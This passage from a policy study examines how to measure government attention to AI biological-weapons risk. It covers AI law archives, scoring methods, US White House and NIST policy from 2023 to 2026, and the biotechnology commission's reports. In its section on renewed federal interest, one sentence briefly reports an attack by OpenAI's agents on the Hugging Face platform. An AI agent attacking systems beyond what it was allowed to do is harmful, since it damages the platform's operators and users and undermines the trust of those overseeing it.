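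Money and staff are better evidence of commitment than words, but a researcher testing whether biodefence readiness made AI risk prominent can easily count the same spending as both. American biodefence spending in 2022, for example, measures readiness. If it also counted as evidence of how seriously Washington took AI biological risk, readiness would explain prominence by definition. The measure of prominence should include only money and posts that officials assigned to the AI risk after 2022, which budgets seldom show separately.

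A budget line that covers both AI and biology may have nothing to do with AI biological risk. ExecutiveGov reports that the US Energy Department is investing more than $500 million over five years in cell research, including predictive models of how cells behave. This money supports science. The Department of Homeland Security has offered up to $999,990 in prizes for algorithms that detect biological threats in genetic data from the environment. That money is for biodefence, but it funds AI as part of the protection.

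Binding duties show what a government is willing to impose on people who may object, but they also depend on its powers. Britain's institute tests models by agreement, so someone who counted only legal duties would give Britain a score near zero no matter how many scientists it hired.

It also matters who must follow a policy. The White House policy of November 2026 on synthetic DNA refers to the intersection of AI and biology, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the policy's duties fall on DNA suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on AI developers. Researchers could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to count it as a response to AI biological risk or as a laboratory rule that would have made sense without AI.

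The number of tests a government runs is a closer measure of what its officials do about a risk from week to week. But an eight-week laboratory trial and a quiz that a computer marks in an hour would each count as one test. The number also depends on how easily testers can turn a worry into questions. SecureBio could turn virology into a written test, but nobody has an equally obvious quiz for whether people rely too much on AI for their opinions. A high count for biology would therefore be some evidence that ease of testing matters, but poor evidence that officials consider biology the greatest danger.

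Hearings and bills show what legislators want to spend time on, or want voters to see them spending time on, but a keyword search would group together bills with quite different aims. Among the Senate bills that the Congressional Research Service lists under AI and biotechnology, S. 4069 would help make biological datasets ready for use in AI models. S. 4363 would have the next biodefence threat assessment examine engineering biology. S. 3952 directly addresses the use of AI to develop chemical, biological and other threats, but also promotes AI research and innovation.

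Counting bills would overstate how prominent the risk is in the United States compared with the United Kingdom and the EU. Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, and most bills fail. In Britain the government controls most of Parliament's time. In the EU the Commission alone can propose most laws, so a small number of EU bills reflects the EU's procedures as much as its level of concern.

### Ready-made collections

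The AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA) is the best-known collection of AI laws. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains it through its Emerging Technology Observatory. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of CSET, so some researchers might use the archive to measure the influence of the network that produced it. Anyone can download the texts and check the coding, so this connection is no reason to distrust the archive.

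According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, an annotator reads each document and decides which of 77 tags apply, and a second annotator reviews the work. The tags cover risk factors, harms, governance strategies, incentives to comply and the sectors where people use AI. The harm tags describe consequences, such as damage to health or financial loss, so a researcher interested in bioweapons would probably do better to search the full texts in the dataset.

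Annotators consider only operative text, the part of a document with practical effect, and ignore explanatory preambles. This rule is reasonable for studying law, but it excludes the sentence that most clearly shows the EU taking up the risk, the list of CBRN and other dangers in the AI Act's preamble.

A label can also make a document look more binding than it is. The Emerging Technology Observatory's AGORA archive, in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan*, lists the White House plan of July 2025 as "enacted". The law firm McDermott, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, described the same document as a set of nonbinding policy goals. Both are right, because in AGORA "enacted" means that officials have approved and finalised a document, whether or not it is binding. The codebook for *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) deals with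 this problem by recording whether a text is a treaty, a statute, an executive order, a ministerial statement or guidance.

AGORA's biggest drawback for this comparison is its uneven coverage. The archive is meant to include every federal AI law and regulation proposed or adopted in the United States since 2020, but documents from elsewhere are added only as opportunities arise. It also changes constantly, so totals may differ between versions. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026), published on 16 June, was version 1.30.0.

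The MIT AI Risk Initiative has used a language model to score AGORA's documents against its list of 24 risks. A document gets 1 if it does not mention the risk, 2 if it mentions it briefly, and 3 if it describes specific measures, usually in at least a paragraph. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) applied these scores to 684 American federal documents, proposed or adopted, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. One of the risks covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, including CBRN weapons.

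In the main results, 112 documents mention this risk and 48 treat it in depth. However, the appendix puts the description of CBRN weapons under the heading for fraud and scams, and the description of fraud under the heading for weapons. If the counts match the descriptions rather than the headings, the correct figures are 160 and 62.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Treated in depth | Rank by mentions | Rank by share in depth |
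|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, by heading | 112 | 48 (43%) | 10th | 3rd |
| The same risk, by description | 160 | 62 (39%) | 7th | 6th |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 (26%) | 17th, tied | 14th |

If the headings are right, weapons and cyberattacks rank tenth for mentions and third for depth, which requires officials to describe what to do about a risk. The ranks are out of 24 for mentions and 23 for depth, because no document mentions the welfare of AI systems. Officials wrote about weapons and cyberattacks three or four times as often as about AI systems with goals of their own. The most common subject was security flaws in AI systems, with 332 documents.

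These counts cannot isolate biology, since a document about computer hacking goes into the same category as one about anthrax. Weapons development also appears in a separate category for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, which 123 documents mention. Adding the two categories together would count some documents twice. Hung and colleagues give a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order.

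The language model probably counted too many documents as covering a risk. A pilot described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* compared five models with six human reviewers, but on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the classifications tend to credit a document with covering a risk when it only contains language about governance. In the notes to its *AI Governance Map*, the initiative says the model classified "governance failure" so poorly that the category's high rank cannot be used. Hung and colleagues still report governance failure as the second most-mentioned risk. Weapons are easier to recognise than governance failure, so the weapons count is probably more reliable, though still approximate.

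The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* lets readers sort more than 1,000 documents by jurisdiction. The documents come from a copy of AGORA made on 23 March 2026, and most are American, so a low European count would mainly reflect how few European texts AGORA had collected by then.

Two older collections cover more countries. OECD.AI, a website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, gathers information on national AI strategies and programmes. Much of it comes from the governments concerned, so a ministry that reports diligently may look more active than one that does more but reports less. The Comparative Agendas Project, which political scientists run, covers the United States, Britain and EU institutions. Its coders assign each hearing, law or speech to one topic from a common list of about twenty broad subjects and two hundred narrower ones. The project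 can show whether legislators spent more time on defence than on health, but a hearing on chatbots and bioweapons might go under defence, health or technology, and would then appear only there. Researchers studying AI biological risk can use both collections to find documents, but they then have to read them.

### Scoring three documents

In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 laws and policies on 29 risks. A text got 0 if it ignored a risk, 1 if it referred to it, 2 if it included some measures and 3 if it also included enforcement. The average was 0.64. The scale is easy to use, but only documents with enforcement can get the top score, so using it means assuming that law matters more than money.

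Suppose instead that a researcher scores the two separately, along with how prominently each text names the risk. She chooses three documents from 2025 in which governments described how they would handle advanced AI: the American AI Action Plan, the British technology secretary's statement to Parliament on the AI Security Institute, and the European code of practice. She scores each document from 0 to 2 on each of the three questions.

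- Place: 0 if the document does not mention biological risk, 1 if it does so in passing, 2 if it is among the main risks named.
- Money and staff: 0 if the document assigns none to the risk, 1 if it gives officials work to do without naming a sum or team, 2 if it identifies a paid team that works on the risk.
- Law: 0 if the document creates or supports no legal duty, 1 if it asks for a duty that officials still have to impose, 2 if it explains how to meet a duty that already exists.

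All three documents get full marks for place. The American plan has a section on investing in biosecurity, as Hopkins notes in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. It assigns work to agencies without specifying a budget, and calls for a condition on federal research money that the White House did not impose until November 2026, so it scores 1 on money and 1 on law. The British statement, published by Parallel Parliament (2025), identifies a team that works on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, but imposes no legal duty. The European code assigns no public money or staff to the risk, but explains how companies can meet duties in the AI Act.

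| Document | Place | Money and staff | Law | Equal weights | Money counts double | Law counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: AI Action Plan, July | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| United Kingdom: statement on the institute, February | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| European Union: code of practice, July | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

With equal weights, the three governments tie exactly, partly because the scale is so coarse. Britain comes first and the European Union last if money counts double, and the order reverses if law counts double. The documents are the same in each case, so the ranking depends on the researcher's view of what matters.

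Small changes in scoring could also change the result. Companies can choose whether to sign the European code, so a stricter scorer might give it 1 for law instead of 2. The United States would then come first when law counts double, with 5 points against 4 for each of the others. Choosing a different British document could matter even more. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* has a title much closer to the American one, but it is about economic growth and presents the institute as one of several conditions for growth. A researcher who chose it would probably rate Britain lower, but the lower rating would not be evidence that ministers took bioweapons less seriously.

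She could avoid much of this by publishing the separate scores and accepting only findings that survive any sensible weighting. The one finding that survives in this example is that all three governments placed biological weapons among the main risks they named. To go further, she would need many more documents and ideally a second scorer who did not know which explanation she preferred.

### Secret work and the new name for AI

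Every public measure leaves out secret work. The European Commission has no weapons laboratories or intelligence agencies, so it probably publishes a larger share of its work on the subject than the American and British governments do. Secrecy also hides more work on weapons than on, say, biased hiring software. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that classified documents may be missing from AGORA. Even so, 415 of their 684 documents mentioned national security, more than any other sector. Public counts therefore probably understate how much attention American and British officials paid to AI biological risk, though nobody outside government can estimate by how much.

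A more unusual problem arose on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Officials had begun using the phrase a week earlier, starting with Trump's speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September. The order, printed by Hindustan Times in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, directs executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. They do not have to change earlier regulations, presidential actions, contracts or grants.

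MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* explains that the order's new term, "SI", covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. A researcher who searched only for "AI" would therefore see an apparent collapse in federal interest in the autumn of 2026. She might mistakenly attribute the drop to the staff cuts that began in 2025 and count it as support for the readiness explanation.

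The break is harder to correct because the old words are still in use. The order does not bind Congress, and the Congressional Research Service was still writing "AI" on 16 November. Laws keep the old term for now, although the president's science adviser had until 28 November to propose a legal definition of SI and say whether it should replace the existing one. Some new documents will contain both terms. ExecutiveGov describes the Energy Department's cell research as work on "SI-ready" biological data, but the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a programme that predates the order, keeps its name.

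Searching for both terms creates new errors. Before the order, "superintelligence" usually meant a hypothetical system far more capable than people, and officials who used the word were often discussing loss of human control. Counting the word to track that fear now also picks up routine announcements about government websites, which makes alarm appear to surge. "SI" is also the standard abbreviation for the International System of Units, which NIST, as a measurement agency, regularly writes about.

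Earlier name changes cause the same problem on a smaller scale. When the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, one of the most common uses of "safety" in British documents disappeared, though the minister said the new name better reflected what the team had always done. The least bad remedy is to search for words that describe the danger, such as "biological weapon", "pathogen" and "CBRN", which none of these renamings changed, and then read each result to see whether it concerns AI, whatever term it uses.

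## The White House and federal agencies, 2023 to 2026

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 covered jobs, housing, immigration and privacy as well as weapons, and biology had an unusually large place in it. The section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats began with a study of all four kinds of weapon. The rest, a second study and a plan for screening orders of synthetic DNA, dealt only with biology.

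Biden also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents collect information from industry, to make companies tell the Commerce Department about their most powerful models. Until the department wrote its own criteria, the duty covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Biological design tools need much less computing than chatbots, so the general threshold would have missed them. EvolutionaryScale, for example, estimated that training its protein model ESM3 took about 10²⁴ operations, ten times the biological threshold but a hundredth of the general one.

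Companies also had to report the results of their own safety tests. The order listed tests for help with biological weapons first, then tests for hacking, for influencing real or virtual events and for models that copy themselves. The list closely resembles the one that seven companies accepted that July, which supports the diffusion explanation. But the lower threshold for biological models was not on the July list, and it suggests that American officials were already thinking about design tools as well as chatbots.

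Biden assigned the studies to existing bodies. He gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to assess how AI might help people make CBRN weapons. The department's office for countering weapons of mass destruction finished the assessment in April 2024 and published the results in June. It concluded that AI could lower barriers for attackers at every level of skill, and that known gaps in American rules on biological and chemical security added to the danger. Given its purpose, the office was unlikely to find no risk, but it also described how AI might help to detect attacks and respond to them.

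The Defense Department commissioned the second study from the National Academies, which published it in March 2025, after Biden had left office. An existing body was available to write a study on biology, but that alone does not explain why biology ranked so high, because Biden also asked his Council of Economic Advisers to study AI's effects on jobs.

The plan for DNA synthesis screening had the longest history. Private companies began working to prevent misuse after researchers synthesised poliovirus in 2002, and in the mid-2000s they developed screening software for voluntary use (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). The health department issued its first full guidance for suppliers in 2010 (AEI, *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*). The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy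 (OSTP) went further in April 2024 with its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which it presented as a way to manage the risks of AI.

ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that anyone who received federal money for life sciences research could buy synthetic DNA, or machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework's rules. Suppliers certified their own compliance, and could do so by posting a statement on a public website, according to the official form, which the archive OMB.report reproduces. This is a good example of what Allison expected of large organisations, because officials adapted a response about twenty years old to a new problem.

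### Testers inside a standards agency

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute two days after Biden signed the order and put it inside NIST. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in fiscal year 2024, less than 0.1% of what the government spent on biodefence in 2022.

In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. By the end of the year, the institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested one model from each company for abilities in biology, hacking and software development. The institute also asked for public comment on the safety of AI models built for chemistry and biology, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security responded in December.

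Biden gave the institute a more formal role on 24 October 2024, when he signed a national security memorandum on AI, a directive to federal agencies. The institute became the companies' main point of contact with the government. It had 180 days to test at least two leading models for threats involving hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and systems that act on their own. The memorandum assigned nuclear questions to the Energy Department and required the agencies to draw up a plan before running classified tests on biology.

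A month later the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Its members came from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, ten of the Energy Department's laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce gave NIST's testers a link to weapons scientists that they had lacked, but it was not the reason they took up biology, which had already been on their agenda for a year.

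### What Trump revoked and what he kept

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty and the lower threshold for biological models. Biden's order had also told funding agencies to impose the DNA framework's conditions on researchers (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*), so revoking it removed much of the basis for enforcing the framework.

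On 5 May 2025 Trump signed an order on the safety and security of biological research, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. His main target was dangerous gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more harmful in order to study it. His administration has embraced the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a Chinese laboratory doing such work. The order therefore had more to do with the politics of the pandemic than with AI, but it determined what happened to the framework, which Biden had justified by pointing to AI.

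In June the Commerce Department renamed the testing institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that national security had been used as a pretext for regulation, and the department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Nobody had demonstrated an AI-assisted biological attack, so "demonstrable" presumably meant that testers could measure the risk. If so, biosecurity remained part of the centre's work partly because its risks were measurable.

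The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Officials proposed a stricter condition on research money and wanted DNA suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. They also wanted CAISI to develop tests of AI models with national security agencies. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they included DNA screening again in their research priorities for the 2027 budget. But the administration had also proposed cutting NIST's research funding by 17 percent, according to the American Institute of Physics. CSIS warned that the proposed cuts to NIST and CAISI threatened bodies on which the Action Plan depended. Congress can ignore a president's budget request, but the request is good evidence that having a role in the plan did not protect the two bodies' funding.

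### From thirty people to none

The steepest cuts were in the White House. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a Washington Post story published on 17 August, reported that as many as 30 people worked there on biosecurity at the end of Biden's term. After Trump's return the team shrank quickly, and at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity. Both claims come from three former officials who withheld their names for fear of professional retaliation.

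The figure of 30 probably covers several offices. One was the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which had 15 employees at its peak in 2024, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. It stood empty from mid-2025 but still existed in law because Congress had established it in 2022, according to National Law Review's *Trump Administration Names New Head of White House Pandemic Response Office* (2025). Two former officials told the Post that the White House had also shut a health security unit at the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. Wider reorganisations broke up parts of the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that dealt with biological threats.

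It is less clear when the unit at the National Security Council closed. In July 2025 the health news service STAT reported that the council's biosecurity directorate had no leader and only one part-time employee, according to *Federal Infrastructure Devoid of Pandemic Preparedness*, a blog post by hogvet51 that reproduces part of the story. The White House may have closed the unit later, or the former officials may have regarded a staff of one part-timer as effectively closed. STAT was reporting on the resignation of Gerald Parker, whom the administration had named in February to lead the pandemic office. He had never formally become its head, according to *Breaking News* (2025), a repost of STAT's newsletter.

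The Post's sources said a small and changing group had since covered the subject. It included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND, two CIA employees with little expertise in the field and an Air Force doctor.

A White House official told the Post that the administration's commitment on AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing", but did not address the questions about staff. The official called Biden's DNA policy inadequate and technically limited despite the number of people who had worked on it. A year earlier, a spokesperson had told STAT that thousands of federal employees worked on biosecurity risks, which is a fair point because most American biodefence has always been in the departments. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* criticises the staff cuts but also faults the separate pandemic office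 for dividing pandemic preparedness from other biodefence work. Former officials tend to think well of the system they served in, but the White House did not dispute their figures.

Spending fell much less than staffing. An analysis by the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, found that spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and declined slightly in Trump's first year, the Post reported, although the administration was proposing further cuts. The biodefence system was still very large, but the small group that coordinated it had almost disappeared, so 2025 is a poor test of the idea that the size of a biodefence system determines how seriously a government takes AI biological risk.

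### The rules of 2026

In early July 2026 the White House began to rebuild that group. It brought in Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official, to lead the pandemic office and returned the epidemiologist Rachel Idowu to the National Security Council. NOTUS quoted a former official as saying that nobody could run the pandemic office "as an army of one".

The policy on high-risk research followed on 28 July. It bans federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research, according to the health department (HHS) press release *Trump Administration Releases New Government-Wide Policy to End Dangerous High-Risk Research* (2026). Officials are to judge projects by their possible consequences rather than against a limited list of pathogens, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*.

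AI is a small part of the policy. The Congressional Research Service explains that a project falls under the ban if its researchers plan to make a dangerous agent from a design produced on a computer. The ban does not cover purely computational work, including developing design software, unless it involves a country or organisation that the government considers a threat. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) likewise found no outright ban on using AI in hazardous biological projects.

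A stricter part of the 2024 framework was due to take effect on 13 October. It required DNA suppliers to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, as well as those that resemble a listed agent. Eleven days before the deadline, the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026). The research policy and the screening standard both moved away from lists, which officials find easiest to use, and the missing guidance suggests why lists are hard to give up.

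On 5 November the White House replaced the framework with its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. Recipients of federal life sciences money must now buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA inside a laboratory), only from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, sets out the terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must run orders through screening software that NIST has verified, check who their customers are and keep records for at least eight years. New synthesisers must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and their eligibility for federal money for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university.

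Experts cautiously welcomed the policy, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in the journal Science. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted suppliers to screen every customer, since the policy covers only federally funded scientists. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy does not apply to the many synthesisers already in use.

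| Policy | Whom it binds | What it does about AI and biology |
|---|---|---|
| AI order, October 2023 | Federal agencies; companies with very large models, which had to report | Lower reporting threshold for biological models; CBRN study; DNA screening plan |
| DNA framework, April 2024 | Recipients of federal life sciences money | Suppliers vouch for their own screening |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Federal agencies; companies volunteer | Biology among the subjects of model tests |
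| Order on biological research, May 2025 | Federal agencies and the researchers they fund | Little directly; orders a replacement for the DNA framework |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Nobody outside government | Proposes stricter DNA screening and tests by CAISI |
| High-risk research policy, July 2026 | Recipients of federal research money | Covers projects that would turn dangerous computer designs into organisms |
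| DNA screening policy, November 2026 | Recipients of federal life sciences money and, through them, suppliers | Verified screening, with penalties |

Apart from Biden's reporting duty, all the obligations in the table on parties outside government work through federal funding, as expected under the legal version of the readiness explanation. AI developers have almost no obligations left.

### Whether attention fell with the staff

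Official documents continued to address AI biological risk while the White House was losing its specialists. CAISI's new remit and the Action Plan both date from the months when staff were leaving the pandemic office. In his speech to the United Nations that September, Trump said he wanted to prevent biological weapons disasters and described AI as a tool that could help.

Action was much slower. Biden's OSTP produced the DNA framework 182 days after he signed his order, two days past its deadline. Trump's OSTP took 549 days to replace it, missing its deadline by 15 months. The research policy was almost 11 months late. A former official told NOTUS that the policies had stalled because the White House officials responsible for them kept changing. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, after Trump's officials dropped the Biden framework, biosecurity "largely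 fell off their radar".

The White House says the delay came from writing something better. This is at least partly true, because the November policy has the verification and penalties that the framework lacked. But 18 months is a long time to add them, given that Trump's order had already asked OSTP for enforcement terms. The loss of staff seems a likelier reason for most of the delay, though it cannot be the only one, because the White House had only just begun to hire specialists again when the new policy appeared.

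Outsiders supplied some of the expertise that the missing staff would have provided. OpenAI briefed the administration in the summer of 2025 and invited more than 50 government experts to its headquarters that July, the month of the Action Plan. A person familiar with the meetings told the Post about further briefings on biological risk in 2026, for the White House and half a dozen agencies. OpenAI was also working to give officials access to Rosalind, a version of its GPT model for biological defence, so it had a product to promote while it briefed them on the risk.

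On 4 June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make DNA screening compulsory. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped to organise the letter, reports that the heads of American companies that make synthetic DNA signed it too. Later that month Senator Jon Ossoff quoted the letter when he wrote to the director of OSTP about the risks of AI and synthetic DNA (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). There is reason for some scepticism about the AI companies' motives, because the costs of the rule would fall mainly on another industry, but the DNA makers' support strengthens the case for it. Hopkins lists industry support, agreement between the parties on national security and a series of biosecurity incidents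 among the reasons screening kept its momentum from one administration to the next, but warns that industry could capture the regulators.

Events outside biology prompted some of the renewed interest. The Post traces the administration's change of mind about overseeing AI to the spring of 2026, when new models proved able to break into computer networks. ChinaTalk also says that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, persuaded people that the biological risks might be real too. Neither event involved a pathogen, so officials may have become more worried about biology largely because they had become more worried about AI.

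The rules of late 2026 are stricter than those of 2024, which is some evidence against the size version of the readiness explanation. The cuts may not have had their full effect yet, because two budget years from the cuts would run into 2027 and Biden-era work may have sustained the subject until then. Even so, a gradual decline should have weakened the rules each year. However, the cuts were a weak test of the size version, because spending fell only slightly.

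The concentration version fits events better, because it predicted uneven losses where expertise was scattered, which is roughly what happened. NIST continued its work on screening standards while the White House offices stood empty. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, a NIST programme page updated in August 2026, describes that work. NIST also lost staff, including Steph Guerra, who had built up its testing of AI models and now works at RAND. Because expertise was spread across agencies, losing one group delayed policy but did not end it.

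The November policy will test capacity better than the events of 2025 did. NIST has to write the screening standards, maintain the definition of a dangerous sequence, and test software and suppliers. The policy comes fully into force in October 2027. The White House has made these duties "subject to the availability of funding" and has not provided enough money for them. Endy doubts that NIST will get the money in time. If it does not, researchers will have to buy from certified suppliers before anyone has the staff to certify them properly.

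## Congress and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology

When the White House tightened DNA screening in November 2026, the new rules applied only to buyers who take federal research money, because binding everyone else would need an act of Congress. By then, members of Congress had been hearing about AI and biological weapons for more than three years. Congress also had a commission on biotechnology, which it had created before ChatGPT came out.

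Senators Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced two bills on AI biological risk in July 2023, days before Amodei testified. One would have told the health department's preparedness office (ASPR) to assess whether people could use AI, including chatbots and open-source models, to develop new pathogens or weapons, according to the Potomac Officers Club, a network for government contractors. The other would have told the health secretary to write a strategy for responding to such misuse.

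Senators Markey and Budd both sat on the Senate's health committee, so they gave the new problem to a biodefence office in a department they already dealt with, as the readiness explanation predicts. But *Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI* (Senator Markey's office, 2023) also lists four outside groups that had endorsed the risk assessment bill by the day of the announcement, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Federation of American Scientists. The idea may have come from these groups. The American Institute of Physics' page tracking the bill, *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*, lists no action after the bill's introduction. Bills that have not passed lapse when a two-year Congress ends.

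### A commission with a different job

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025) explains. The commission was to review advances in biotechnology and related fields, and to advise on how the United States could develop and protect them for national security. Its members were two senators, two representatives and eight people from outside Congress, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Jason Kelly, who ran the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, was its first chair, and Senator Todd Young had replaced him by April 2025.

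NSCEB was an advisory body with no laboratories or regulatory power, so it was not part of the country's biodefence system in the way that the Army's laboratories were. It did have access to that system. Between May and November 2023 its staff contacted the Pentagon's office for CBRN defence, the CIA and the weapons laboratories at Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, according to NSCEB's *Interim Report* (2023). They also contacted the Foreign Agricultural Service and officials who deal with pesticides and rural businesses.

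The interim report divides the commission's future work into three parts: preparing the government for an "age of biology" (six pages), accelerating innovation (ten pages) and preventing misuse (three pages). In the section on misuse, commissioners called existing oversight insufficient, noted that nobody had codified good practice for screening DNA orders, and promised to study this. The three bills they had already drafted came out of a concern for food security, and one would have given the Agriculture Department a senior adviser on national security.

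In January 2024 NSCEB staff published four short papers on the convergence of AI and biotechnology, often written "AIxBio". The commission had not formally adopted their contents. The introductory paper, reprinted in the National Academies' *Workshop Background Reading* (2024), lists three risks. The first is a missed opportunity, in which Americans fail to use AI in biotechnology and lose ground to competitors. The second is inaccurate results that waste researchers' time, and the third is help with making a harmful biological agent.

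In another paper, the staff sorted the dangers by tool and user. They were not yet worried about experts using chatbots or amateurs using biological design tools. A chatbot might lead a beginner to think he knew how to make a weapon when he did not. They worried most about experts using design tools, who might produce a more harmful pathogen or one that screening would miss. Citing RAND's study, they judged that chatbots did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon at the time.

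This was nearly the opposite of what Amodei had emphasized six months earlier. It also counts against the idea that officials prefer risks they can put on a list. But the staff worked for a commission on biotechnology, and design tools were closer to their subject than chatbots were.

### The argument over competition

NSCEB's *Policy Options for AIxBio*, the last of the four papers, offers 11 ideas. Seven are meant to promote innovation, for example by dedicating a powerful computer to biology or building a national network of laboratories that scientists can use remotely. Two concern oversight of AI models. One is an independent group under NIST that would assess models for biological risks, quickly enough not to hold up innovation. The other two ideas are meant to help officials look ahead, through a yearly intelligence assessment of threats and a study comparing American biotechnology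 with that of rival countries. The staff wanted the comparison so that officials could adjust oversight and avoid giving up any competitive advantage.

Four organisations objected to that last reason in a joint response on 9 April 2024: the Federation of American Scientists, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University. Their *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024) praised much of the commission's work and agreed that the government should know how its rivals were doing. But the organisations thought officials should decide how strict to be mainly by asking what would protect the public from a pandemic.

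They asked the commission to concentrate on AI that would make it easier to bring back extinct viruses, or to create new ones, that could start a pandemic. They wanted developers of highly capable models to be required to test for these dangers before release, and every DNA supplier to be required to screen every order and customer. They also wanted conditions on some of the ideas for promoting innovation, such as requiring the remote laboratories to have rules for checking users and samples by the time they open.

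Hopkins and colleagues argued that such a narrow focus would not obstruct the vast majority of work on AI and biotechnology. I think this is a good answer to the commission's worry, because strict rules for a few extreme cases need not burden the industry much. But it depends on whether testers can recognise those cases, which is hardest with design tools.

Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins, who co-wrote the response, had already testified to a Senate subcommittee in November 2023, at a hearing on AI in health care where biosecurity was only part of his testimony. By December 2025 the subject had its own hearing, "Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology", at which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security testified again. A small group of organisations thus kept bringing the concern to Congress, as we would expect from the diffusion explanation.

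### The final report

The commission published its final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, on 8 April 2025. The main one of its 49 recommendations was that the government spend at least $15 billion on biotechnology over five years, chiefly to attract private investment. The report opens with an imaginary crisis over Taiwan, in which China withholds a cancer cure that American patients rely on. Commissioners summed up their strategy as "make America innovate faster, and slow China down".

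The commission asked what would happen if an adversary engineered pathogens and used them against Americans, and argued that mastering biotechnology was the best deterrent. But the adversary it had in mind was usually a state. Four short scenarios describe what might happen if the United States fails to act: genetically enhanced soldiers attack American forces, microbes eat away at bridges, modified crop diseases empty shops, and foreign suppliers cut off medicines. None involves an engineered disease spreading among people or a beginner using a chatbot.

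Testing chatbots and screening DNA orders make sense against a lone attacker but would do little to stop a government with its own laboratories and DNA synthesisers. Commissioners who were thinking about China therefore looked to investment, limits on Chinese access to American data and research, and better defences.

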